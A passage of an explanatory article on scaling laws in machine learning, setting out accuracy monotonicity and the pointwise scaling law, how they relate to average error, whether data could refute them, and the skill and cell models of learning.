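# Accuracy monotonicity and pointwise scaling laws in machine learning

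## What scaling laws measure, and what an average leaves out

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula for how a model's average error falls as training data, model size or computing power increases. Developers fit these formulas to small training runs and use them to plan larger ones. Because the formula predicts an average over many test cases, it does not show how error changes on any single one. In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun and colleagues defined two properties that would describe individual test cases, neither of which follows from ordinary scaling laws. Under accuracy monotonicity, more training never lowers the chance of a right answer on any test case. Under the pointwise scaling law, one power-law bound on error covers every test case once there is enough training.

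### A recipe, a seed and a model

A learning algorithm produces models. A model is a program with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The algorithm takes two inputs, a training resource n and a seed. Depending on what the experimenter varies, n may be the number of training examples, the number of training steps, the size of the model or the total compute. The seed fixes the random choices in the run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Changing only the seed produces another model that is about as good overall but gets some different answers right.

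An example z = (x, y) is one test input with its correct answer, such as a photograph x and the label y = "cat". A single model trained at n = 10,000 either labels the photograph correctly or doesn't, and the seed may have decided which, so one model is not enough to measure how well the recipe does on this photograph. The recipe's pointwise accuracy on an example is the probability, over seeds and any other randomness in training, that a model trained with resource n gets it right. If 70 of 100 models trained from different seeds label the photograph correctly, the estimate is 0.7, give or take about five percentage points.

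Language models add a second source of chance. They usually choose their words by random sampling, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses both sources. It tests Delphi, a series of language models that the open Marin project trained with one recipe at increasing compute budgets, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. It samples 64 answers to every question from each model. It uses three models with different seeds at every budget except the largest, where it has only one. This is typical, because repeating a large training run takes a lot of compute.

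### Loss, accuracy and the learning curve

A loss is a score for one prediction, and lower is better. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Language models are trained on a finer measure. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used the average of this loss over stretches of 1,024 tokens as their main measure in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. This loss changes whenever the probability of the actual next token changes, but accuracy often changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable,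 so graphs of the two can look very different for the same models.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the standard definitions. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh case from the distribution of interest. Because one training set may be luckier than another, they average the risk over many training sets of size n, and the plot of that average against n is the learning curve. (A training curve is something else, the progress of one model during one run, although many researchers use the two names interchangeably.)

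Each point on a learning curve is an average over both examples and training randomness. Viering and Loog average over examples first, which hides how accuracy differs from one example to another. Averaging over seeds first gives a pointwise accuracy for each example, and averaging those over the test distribution gives the same global accuracy.

### The aggregate law

The usual formula for a learning curve is a power law plus a floor:

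L(n) = E + k · n^(−α)

Here L is the average loss or error, k and α are positive constants fitted to data, and E is the irreducible error, the part that no amount of the resource removes. The rest, k · n^(−α), is the reducible error. Because it follows a power law, multiplying n by any factor c multiplies the reducible error by c^(−α), whatever the starting value of n. Doubling n, for example, multiplies it by 2^(−α). On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible error is a straight line with slope −α.

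Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. Suppose a recipe has an error floor of 5% and an error rate of 25% with 1,000 training examples, so that 20 points are reducible. If α is 0.5, each halving takes four times as much data, so the error rate falls to 15% with 4,000 examples and to 10% with 16,000. If α is 0.1, each halving takes 1,024 times as much data, so reaching 15% takes about a million examples and reaching 10% takes about a billion.

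The causes of the floor listed in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) include mislabelled data and the Bayes error, which is the uncertainty left when the input does not determine the answer. For text, the floor should correspond to the entropy of the language, since even a perfect predictor cannot determine which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. Leaving E out of the fit makes the fitted exponent too small. In the case above with α = 0.5, a straight line through the total error would give an exponent of 0.33 over the first sixteenfold increase in data and 0.17 over the next. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that in practice this mistake can make exponents too small by more than a factor of two.

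E is itself an average. A floor of 5% might mean that every example keeps a 5% chance of error at any scale, or that one example in twenty has a wrong label and a good model's correct answer to it always counts as an error.

### Where the laws came from

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models on increasing amounts of data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four fields, but the exponents were usually between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better model designs shifted the curve down without making it steeper. Kaplan and colleagues then found power laws for language models in model size, data and compute, with trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and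 fitted a single formula for loss, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

| Task and resource | Exponent α | Factor that halves the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, data (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.309 | about 9 |
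| Speech recognition, data (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.299 | about 10 |
| Translation, data (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.128 | about 225 |
| Language modelling by words, data (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | about 39,000 |
| Language modelling, data (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | about 1,500 |
| Language modelling, parameters (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.076 | about 9,000 |
| Language modelling, compute (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.050 | about 1 million |

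Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, so the factor in their rows halves the whole loss, if the trend lasts that long. They expected it to flatten eventually. Because the exponents are small, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%. But *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that the laws mattered because they held over so wide a range that researchers could use small models to predict the loss of large ones.

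The forecasts were sometimes wrong. For a tenfold larger compute budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule (how training steps shrink over time) for runs of every length. They also pointed to the small models in the earlier fits. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute.

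### How well the laws hold now

Scaling laws have a good record of predicting loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study disagreed with a standard formula for every model, by up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with the alternative counts barely changed its constants. The most impressive single test is a forecast that the Marin team registered in advance. In the model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the team reports that a law fitted to the smaller Delphi models predicted the final loss of the largest to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the large run.

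Scaling laws need careful handling. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for them in models of 4 to 34 million parameters, a range that others had dismissed as unreliable. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. A law appeared with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256, but even then they found that extrapolation compounds small errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, which seems about right. Viering and Loog reviewed many kinds of learning algorithm besides neural networks and found that no single shape fits all learning curves, and that performance sometimes worsens with more data.

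Benchmark accuracy is much less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. The results also depended on the experimental set-up. Accuracy on one benchmark of common-sense questions rose and then fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's.

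Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained their own models with a fixed ratio of data to parameters and fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of accuracy, after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. On twelve benchmarks, their forecasts for larger held-out runs were off by two percentage points on average, though by 5.6 on GSM8K. Those runs used at most 6.7 times more compute than the largest run in the fit, and the fit excluded runs that scored within five points of chance.

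Forecasting across larger gaps in compute is harder because small models score close to zero on hard benchmarks, which leaves no trend to extend. The Marin team found that benchmark scores stayed near chance below roughly 10^21 operations of training compute, even though the probabilities behind the answers were already improving smoothly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to forecast the GSM8K accuracy of the largest Delphi model, which was 25.9%, from models trained with a thousandth of its compute or less. A standard law's forecast was off by 13 points. They then made the questions gradually easier by letting a stronger model that had the worked solution influence each choice of word, and fitted one law to compute and amount of help together. That law's forecast for zero help was within 3 points. So average accuracy seems predictable across small gaps in compute when the training recipe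 is fixed, but across large gaps only with extra information of this kind.

### Ten examples

An aggregate law can correctly forecast that average error will fall from 20% to 10% without determining what happens to any particular example. Krajewski and colleagues note that a benchmark's accuracy aggregates behaviours on individual examples, and that OpenAI, in its GPT-4 report, had seen performance on single problems get worse while the average followed a smooth trend. The table uses a test of ten examples to show how much individual results can vary for the same change in average error. Each column gives a possible probability of error on each example before and after the extra training.

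| Example | Even gain | One solved | Swap | Wide small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.125 |
| 4 to 10, each | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.125 |
| Average | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 |

In "Even gain", the average describes every example exactly. In "One solved", it describes none of them, because nine examples do not change and the tenth goes from always wrong to always right. Accuracy monotonicity holds in both cases. It fails in "Swap", where the recipe gains two examples but loses one that it always used to get right. It also fails in "Wide small loss", where eight of the ten examples become less reliable while the average error halves. No more than eight could become less reliable for the same drop in average error, because a single example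 cannot improve enough to offset losses on the other nine.

Training one model before and one after and comparing their answers would not settle the matter either. Under "Even gain", an example has an 80% chance of being right the first time and a 10% chance of being wrong the second, so with independent seeds it goes from right to wrong with probability 0.08. Ten examples therefore produce 0.8 apparent losses on average, and if the errors on different examples are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 57%. Under "Swap" there is always exactly one loss. So when one right answer turns wrong between two models, we cannot tell whether the recipe has become worse at that example or the second seed was unlucky. Distinguishing the two requires several models at each level of training, or some other way to estimate the probability of getting each example right.

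## The two properties, and what follows from them by logic alone

Both properties are statements about a recipe's pointwise accuracy, so an unlucky seed does not count against either of them. Write Acc_z(n) for that accuracy on example z with resource n, and Z for the set of examples of interest. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, accuracy monotonicity, the condition that accuracy never falls on any example, holds if

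Acc_z(n) ≥ Acc_z(n′) for every z in Z, whenever n ≥ n′.

The pointwise scaling law holds if there are positive constants C and α such that

Acc_z(n) ≥ 1 − C · n^(−α) for every z in Z, once n is at least some n₀.

The same C and α must work for every example, so one decreasing power law in n bounds the error on all of them. With C = 10 and α = 0.5, the bound is 1 at n = 100, which rules nothing out, but it falls to 0.1 at n = 10,000 and 0.01 at n = 1,000,000. The threshold n₀ is unnecessary, because a large enough C raises the bound above 1 for every n below n₀.

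Both properties make sense only when each input in Z has one correct answer and the test labels are right. Suppose Z contained the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once labelled "dog". No model can be right on both, so the two errors always add up to at least 1 and the pointwise law fails. If "cat" and "dog" are the only possible answers, accuracy monotonicity could hold only if the recipe's chance of answering "cat" never changed. Kaplun and colleagues note in a footnote to *Deconstructing Distributions* that accuracy on wrongly labelled examples will naturally fall as global accuracy rises.

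### The accuracy profile and its score

An accuracy profile plots the accuracy on one example against global accuracy instead of n. Its height at a global accuracy of 80% is Acc_z(n) for the n at which the recipe reaches 80%. Using global accuracy puts different resources on one axis, so researchers can compare longer training with larger models. The definition works only if global accuracy never falls as n grows. Kaplun and colleagues assume this for convenience and note that stopping training early can ensure it. The average of all the profiles is the diagonal line, because global accuracy is by definition the average pointwise accuracy. If one example's profile lies below the diagonal at some level, others must lie above it there.

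The non-monotonicity score is the total downward movement of a profile. For a profile A_z(p), where p is global accuracy, the formula in *Deconstructing Distributions* is

score = ∫₀¹ max(0, −dA_z/dp) dp.

The integral adds up only the falls in a profile. A profile that goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.9 scores 0.2, the size of its one fall, however much global accuracy changed during that fall. Comparing only the first and last values would show a gain of 0.4 and miss the fall. As long as global accuracy keeps rising with n, accuracy monotonicity is equivalent to a score of zero on every example.

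Kaplun and colleagues count an example as non-monotone when its score exceeds 0.1. They also state that the score cannot exceed the height of the range in which the profile lies, which is true only of profiles with a single falling stretch. A profile that goes 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 has a score of 1.6. This error matters little in itself, but because the score adds up every fall, small falls can produce a high score even when they are only noise. Suppose the true accuracy on an example is 0.5 throughout, and a researcher estimates it from 50 new models at each of 20 levels of training. Chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.76. Smoothing the curves first, as Kaplun and colleagues did in their image experiments, reduces the problem.

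### Why neither property implies the other

Neither the pointwise law nor accuracy monotonicity implies the other. Kaplun and colleagues call the law a "weaker version" of monotonicity, and it is weaker in that it allows accuracy to dip. But it also requires the error on every example to approach zero at a minimum speed, whereas monotonicity doesn't require any improvement.

If a recipe's accuracy climbs to 0.9 on every example and then stays there, accuracy never falls, but the pointwise law fails because C · n^(−α) eventually drops below the remaining error of 0.1 for any C and α. The law can fail even when the error on every example reaches zero. This happens if there are infinitely many examples, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and models always get example k wrong until n reaches k and always get it right from then on. At any n, example n + 1 still has an error of 1, so a bound that holds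 for all the examples can never fall below 1, as C · n^(−α) eventually does.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026), a theory of where scaling laws come from, treats the task as an endless list of patterns. The error is close to zero on patterns up to a frontier and close to its maximum beyond it, and extra resources push the frontier outward. The theory assumes monotonicity for each pattern, on the ground that additional resources naturally should not degrade performance. Its success in deriving scaling laws is therefore not evidence that real recipes are monotone.

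A recipe can also obey the law while its accuracy on an example falls. Suppose C = 1 and α = 0.5, so the ceiling on error is 0.1 at n = 100 and about 0.071 at n = 200. A recipe whose error on some example rises from 1% at n = 100 to 7% at n = 200 obeys the law, although its accuracy on that example has fallen by six points. The law does limit the size of such falls. Accuracy is at most 1, and after n it stays above 1 − C · n^(−α), so any fall that begins after n is smaller than C · n^(−α). The law does not limit the number of falls, so a recipe that obeys it could still have a high non-monotonicity score on some examples.

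### From single examples to averages

Accuracy monotonicity holds exactly when global accuracy never falls under any test distribution. If accuracy never falls on any example, no weighted average of those accuracies can fall. Conversely, a test distribution can put all its weight on a single example z. Global accuracy is then Acc_z(n), so if it never falls for any z, accuracy monotonicity holds. Only the test distribution changes in this argument, while the recipe and its training data stay the same.

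The property matters in practice mainly because, if it holds, extra training cannot hurt any user, whatever mix of cases that user has. If it fails on even one example, extra training makes the recipe worse for some mix of cases.

If the pointwise law holds, so that the error on every example is at most C · n^(−α), then the average error under every test distribution is also at most C · n^(−α). This power-law upper bound is slightly weaker than the aggregate laws that researchers fit to data, because the average could fall faster than the bound or fall unevenly below it. Conversely, if the same bound holds under every test distribution, the pointwise law holds, because some distributions consist of a single example.

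Better average accuracy on one test distribution, which is usually all researchers have, does not establish accuracy monotonicity. Suppose a test has 100 equally likely examples, and before extra training a recipe is always right on 80 of them and always wrong on the other 20. Afterwards it has gained 14 examples and lost 4, so its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but accuracy monotonicity is false. If a user meets cases like each of the four lost examples 3.5 times as often as cases like each of the others, the gains and losses cancel. The four then make up about 13% of the user's cases, compared with 4% of the test. If they are any more common than that, the extra training lowers accuracy for this user.

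*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls the lost examples negative flips and the gained ones positive flips. It defines the negative flip rate as negative flips as a share of all examples, which is 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of examples the old model got right, which gives 5% for the same update. Figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

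Both definitions also compare one old model with one new model, so the results depend partly on the random seed. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. Each classified 78.3% of a standard set of test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If half of these disagreements were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%, even though the training recipe was the same. In the example of 100, every pointwise accuracy was 0 or 1, so each flip was a real change in pointwise accuracy and not due to luck.

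Whether an aggregate law on one distribution implies the pointwise law depends on whether the number of examples is finite. In the infinite numbered list above, the average error at n is the combined weight of the examples after n. With suitable weights this is an exact power law, but the pointwise law fails. In a finite test with N equally likely examples, the error on any one example is at most N times the average. So if the average error is below K · n^(−α), with no floor, the pointwise law holds with C = N · K. This implication is valid but useless in practice, because for a test of 10,000 examples and an exponent of 0.1, the bound on each example's error becomes informative only with 10^40 times as much of the resource as the bound on the average needs.

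### What an average does guarantee

A low average error still limits how bad things can be on individual examples. Suppose the average error is 5%. If more than 10% of examples had an error of one half or more, those examples alone would contribute more than 5% to the average, which is impossible. So at most 10% of examples can be that bad. This is a case of Markov's inequality, which for errors reads

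share of examples with error at least t ≤ average error / t.

With the same 5% average, at most half of the examples can have an error of 0.1 or more, and at most about 5.6% can have an error of 0.9 or more. Without further information, these are the tightest possible limits. An average of 5% can come from an error of one half on a tenth of the examples and zero on the rest.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use the same inequality to show that a majority vote among models errs at most twice as often as the average model. They show that the vote can be that bad, but they consider such cases pathological and exclude them with a condition they call competence. Competence requires that, for every t from 0 to one half, at least as many examples have an error between t and one half as between one half and 1 − t. They found that this held broadly across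 their image, text and tabular tasks. Competence removes the factor of two, so if the average error is 5%, at most 5% of examples can have an error of one half or more. Competence seems a reasonable assumption for ordinary classifiers, although it would need checking for each new recipe.

Averages also limit regressions. Suppose accuracy on an example was 0.9 with less training and is 0.7 with more. The drop is 0.2 and the new error is 0.3. In general the drop on an example can never exceed the new error on it, because the old accuracy was at most 1. Counting examples with no drop as zero and averaging over all of them gives

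average drop ≤ new average error.

In the example of 100, the average drop is 4 points and the new average error is 10%. If the new average error were 1%, the average drop could be at most one point, and by Markov's inequality at most 2% of examples could have lost 50 points of accuracy or more. Regressions must therefore become rare or small as average error approaches zero. If average error levels off above zero, the limit on regressions stops shrinking too.

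The same limit applies to two single models. Yan and colleagues point out that the negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate. In one of their tests, they trained the same kind of image classifier twice. The new model's error rate was 30.3% and the negative flip rate was 6.4%, about a fifth of the maximum. If the two models' errors had been independent, the expected negative flip rate would have been the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate, or about 21%. The actual rate was lower because the models mostly failed on the same images.

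Both bounds limit regressions as a share of all examples, but every remaining error could still be a regression. If a recipe improves from 98% to 99% accuracy, the 1% it gets wrong afterward could consist entirely of examples it previously got right. The bound on drops also applies only to a comparison between two levels of n. Over many steps, the drops can add up to more than the final error, so a recipe with excellent final average accuracy may still have high non-monotonicity scores.

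### Looser variants

Both properties are strict, since a single counterexample breaks either one. The table compares them with some looser versions. In it, "error" means 1 − Acc_z(n), and each condition must hold for every example.

| Property | Condition on each example | Could finite data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy monotonicity | Accuracy never falls | Yes |
| Pointwise law with stated constants | Error ≤ C · n^(−α), with C and α chosen in advance | Yes |
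| Pointwise law as defined | Error ≤ C · n^(−α), for some shared C and α | No |
| Separate constants | Error ≤ C_z · n^(−α_z), with constants that depend on the example | No |
| Error floor | Error ≤ E_z + C · n^(−α) | Only with floors and constants chosen in advance |
| Eventual monotonicity | Accuracy never falls once n ≥ N | Only with N chosen in advance |
| Tolerated score | Non-monotonicity score ≤ s, with s chosen in advance | Yes |

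**Separate constants.** On a finite test this version is equivalent to the original, because the largest C_z and the smallest α_z work for every example. On an infinite set of examples it can be much weaker. Suppose the error on example k is (1/k) · e^(−n/k). Error on each example then falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. But at each n the largest error is on example n and is about 0.37/n, so the largest error over all examples falls only in proportion to 1/n. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for data distributions. Classical learning theory uses constants that hold for all distributions at once. The paper shows that if the constants may depend on the distribution, average error can fall exponentially for every distribution, even where the worst case over distributions falls only as 1/n.

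Giving each example z its own error floor E_z would allow for wrong labels and ambiguous inputs. A single floor for all examples would not help much, because it would have to be close to 1 to cover the wrongly labelled ones, and the law would then barely constrain the error on any example. The floors must also come from outside information, such as several people labelling the same image. Otherwise a researcher could set E_z = 1 wherever the law seemed to fail.

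Adding a floor does not make accuracy monotonicity hold either. If a test example is mislabeled and there are ten possible labels, an untrained model guesses that wrong label about 10% of the time, while a perfect model never picks it. Measured accuracy on that example must therefore fall by about 0.1, even if nothing is wrong with the recipe. It is better to correct or remove mislabeled examples before testing.

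**Eventual monotonicity.** Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, define a weak form of monotonicity in which average error must not rise once the training set has at least N examples. They introduced it because the average error of some learning algorithms is known to rise over a certain range of training set sizes. Applied to single examples, the definition would allow accuracy on an example to fall while the training set is smaller than N, but not after that.

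Their definition also covers all data distributions, but it differs from the equivalence above because changing the distribution changes the training data as well as the test data. A distribution with all its weight on one example would produce a training set containing only that example, which most algorithms would learn easily. So an algorithm's accuracy on individual examples may fall even if its average error never rises under any distribution in their sense.

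The **tolerated score** version allows small dips on every example, up to a total of s. One choice for s is 0.1, the cutoff Kaplun and colleagues use to classify examples. This is probably the most useful of the looser versions, because it ignores trivial falls but an experiment could still contradict it.

### What finite data could refute

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) uses birds to illustrate when evidence can refute a claim. One non-black raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no finite number of observations refutes "all but finitely many swans are white", because any black swans seen so far could be the exceptions.

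One real fall on one example refutes accuracy monotonicity. A claim that a profile's falls total no more than a tolerated score s can also be refuted. Measuring the profile at only a few levels can miss falls but cannot create them, so if the true accuracies at those levels already fall by more than s in total, the claim is false. Observed falls cannot refute eventual monotonicity unless the claim specifies in advance the level N after which accuracy never falls, because every fall observed so far could have come before N.

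No finite set of results can refute the pointwise law as defined, because a large enough C fits any such set. With α = 0.1 and C = 8, the ceiling on error stays above 1 until n passes a billion, so even a recipe that had always been wrong up to that point would satisfy the law. Letting the constants vary by example makes refutation harder. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) notes that, when constants may depend on the distribution, a lower bound on error must hold for a single distribution at infinitely many n. By analogy, refuting the version with separate constants would take one example whose error exceeds each possible power law at infinitely many n.

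The pointwise law can still guide research. Researchers can try C = 1 and α = 1, then C = 2 and α = 1/2, then C = 3 and α = 1/3, and so on, moving to the next pair whenever an example violates the current one. The revisions eventually stop if and only if the law is true. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) calls hypotheses of this kind verifiable in the limit. However, researchers following this procedure would not know when they had made the last revision. A more practical test is to estimate C and α from small training runs, publish them, and then check them against every example in a larger run. The Marin team registered a forecast of this form for average loss, and researchers could do the same for single examples.

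All of this assumes that the accuracies are known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from a limited number of seeds, and any set of right and wrong answers is logically possible under almost any true accuracy. Genin and Kelly therefore define refutation relative to a chosen chance of error. For example, enough tosses can refute the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair, with as small a risk of error as the researcher likes, but no number of tosses can verify it, because the coin could always be very slightly biased. Accuracy monotonicity can likewise be refuted but not verified, because the noise in any experiment can mask a very small fall in accuracy.

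False alarms become a serious problem when many examples are tested. Suppose 70 of 100 models are right on an example at one level of training, and 50 of 100 new models are right at the next. If the true accuracy were 0.6 both times, a fall at least that large would occur by chance about once in 400 comparisons. For an example chosen in advance, that is fairly strong evidence of a real fall. But in a test of 10,000 such examples, around 25 would show a fall that large even if no true accuracy had changed. A sound refutation therefore needs either a stricter standard for each example or a second set of seeds to recheck the examples with the largest falls in the first.

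## Models of learning in which every example is guaranteed to improve

Experiments can refute accuracy monotonicity but never verify it, so an argument for it has to come from theory. Kaplun and colleagues give such an argument for three mathematical models of learning in Theorem 5.1 of *Deconstructing Distributions*. The skill model gives every classifier one level of skill and every example one level of difficulty. The cell model divides the input space into smaller and smaller cells. Bayesian inference starts from a probability for each possible answer and updates it as data arrive. According to the theorem, accuracy monotonicity holds for the skill model and for Bayesian inference with correct starting probabilities, and the pointwise scaling law holds for the cell model. Each proof depends on a strong assumption, and the Bayesian proof establishes less than the theorem states.

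### One skill against one difficulty

The skill model began as an explanation of a pattern in test scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two standard image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Widely used classifiers were about 11 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking hardly changed, and new accuracy was close to a linear function of old accuracy. The linear fit improved on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with the number t for which Φ(t) = a, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below t.

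To show how such a line could arise, Recht and colleagues gave each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty d, and set

chance of a right answer = Φ(s − d).

A classifier whose skill equals an example's difficulty is right half the time. It is right 84% of the time if its skill is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 98% of the time if its skill is two units higher. When the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has accuracy Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). On the probit scale, this accuracy is a linear function of s, so the probit-scaled accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other.

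Raising the skill s raises Φ(s − d) for every d, so global accuracy rises exactly when skill does. If global accuracy never falls as n grows, as Kaplun and colleagues assume, then neither skill nor accuracy on any example falls, so accuracy monotonicity holds.

The skill model also has a property that Kaplun and colleagues call universality of example difficulty. A set of learning algorithms has this property if they all rank examples in the same order, meaning that whenever one algorithm is at least as accurate on example z′ as on z, so is every other. In the skill model, this order is given by the examples' difficulties. A shared order does not prevent accuracy from falling on some examples. If a recipe's accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.8 on an easy example and rose from 0.2 to 0.7 on a hard one, the order would be unchanged and average accuracy would rise.

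No example can lose accuracy in this model because the curve Φ(s − d) has a fixed shape, and training can only slide it toward harder examples. If training also made the curve flatter or steeper, the old and new curves would cross, and all the examples on one side of the crossing would lose accuracy. Methods for forecasting answers to benchmark questions use the same curve, and its shape matters just as much there.

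The proof also assumes that skill depends only on n, although different seeds could produce different skills. Suppose every seed starts with a skill of 0, and more training takes half the seeds to 3 and half to −1. On an example of difficulty 1, accuracy rises from 0.16 to 0.5. On one of difficulty −1, it falls from 0.84 to 0.75, because the seeds with a skill of −1 now fail on it half the time. On a test with equal numbers of both, global accuracy rises from 50% to 62.5%. Excluding such cases requires the whole distribution of skills to shift upward, not just its average.

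With two skills, the guarantee fails when training improves one skill but weakens the other. Suppose 90% of test examples depend on recognising shapes and 10% on recognising textures, all with difficulty 0. If extra training raises the shape skill from 0 to 2 and lowers the texture skill from 0.5 to 0, global accuracy rises from 52% to 93%, but accuracy on the texture examples falls from 69% to 50%.

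Judging by benchmark scores, a single skill is a good but inexact approximation of what language models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number, which predicts benchmark scores well even though some models specialise. Using much the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies one large general component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps on its own, but weak at vision and mathematics. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model with four skills, in which mathematics depends mostly on the amount of training data and common-sense reasoning mostly on model size. A developer who spent a larger budget training a smaller model on far more data might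 therefore gain in mathematics and lose in common sense. All three analyses use whole-benchmark scores, so they could easily miss skills that matter for only a few questions.

The straight line relating accuracies on two test sets is not strong evidence for a single skill either. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derived an approximate line without any skill number, by assuming that a weaker classifier is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong and that the two test sets are not too different. In every pair of the 66 ImageNet classifiers, the weaker was right and the stronger wrong on fewer than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs this happened on fewer than 5%.

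Shares this small could come entirely from chance, since changing only the seed produced shares of about 5% in each direction for Yan and colleagues' two classifiers. Mania and Sra's figures are therefore compatible with accuracy monotonicity, but also with real losses on a few percent of images. Recht and colleagues warned that their skill model "should not be seen as the true explanation", and that warning still seems right.

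### Cutting the input space into cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed the cell model to explain why loss follows a power law in model size. In its simplest form, the model approximates a function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, by dividing the input space into n equal cubes and using one constant value in each. The function f is Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points differ by at most λ times the distance between them, for some constant λ.

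The sides of the cubes have length n^(−1/d), so two points in the same cube are at most √d · n^(−1/d) apart. If the constant in each cube is the value of f at some point of that cube, then at every input x

error at x ≤ λ · √d · n^(−1/d).

Sharma and Kaplan averaged the squared error over all inputs, but the bound holds at each input, so Kaplun and colleagues could turn the argument into a pointwise law. They describe the approximation as piecewise linear, although n^(−1/d) is the rate for a piecewise constant approximation. With linear pieces and a smooth f, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−2/d), and the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/d).

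Halving the piecewise constant bound takes 2^d times as many cells, or 1,024 times as many when d is 10. Photographs have many thousands of pixels, so the theory would predict almost no progress if d were the number of pixels. Sharma and Kaplan take d to be the number of independent directions in which the data vary once a network has discarded irrelevant detail. In experiments where one network learned to imitate another, the exponents closely matched 4/d. For language models, the measured exponent corresponded to a d of about 53, but direct measurements of d gave at least 90. This gap is consistent with the theory, which only limits how slowly the loss can fall.

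*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied similar reasoning to training data. Suppose a model matches the true function exactly at n randomly chosen training inputs, and both functions are Lipschitz. The error at a test input is then at most a constant times its distance from the nearest training input, and the average distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d).

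Bahri and colleagues average this distance over test inputs, which is enough for an aggregate law. The pointwise law requires the expected distance from every test input to shrink at the same rate, with one shared constant. This holds if the data are evenly spread. If they are a thousand times sparser around some input, the constant has to be 1,000^(1/d) times larger there, which is about 32 times for d = 2 but only twice for d = 10. The bound never approaches zero for an input at some fixed distance from everything the training distribution can produce. The proof also fails if the fitted function varies more and more sharply as n grows. Wrong training labels are another problem, since a model that reproduces them exactly will usually be wrong on nearby inputs.

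Even where the bound holds, the error at a given input need not keep falling. An example is approximating f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1 by dividing the interval into n equal cells and using each cell's midpoint as its constant.

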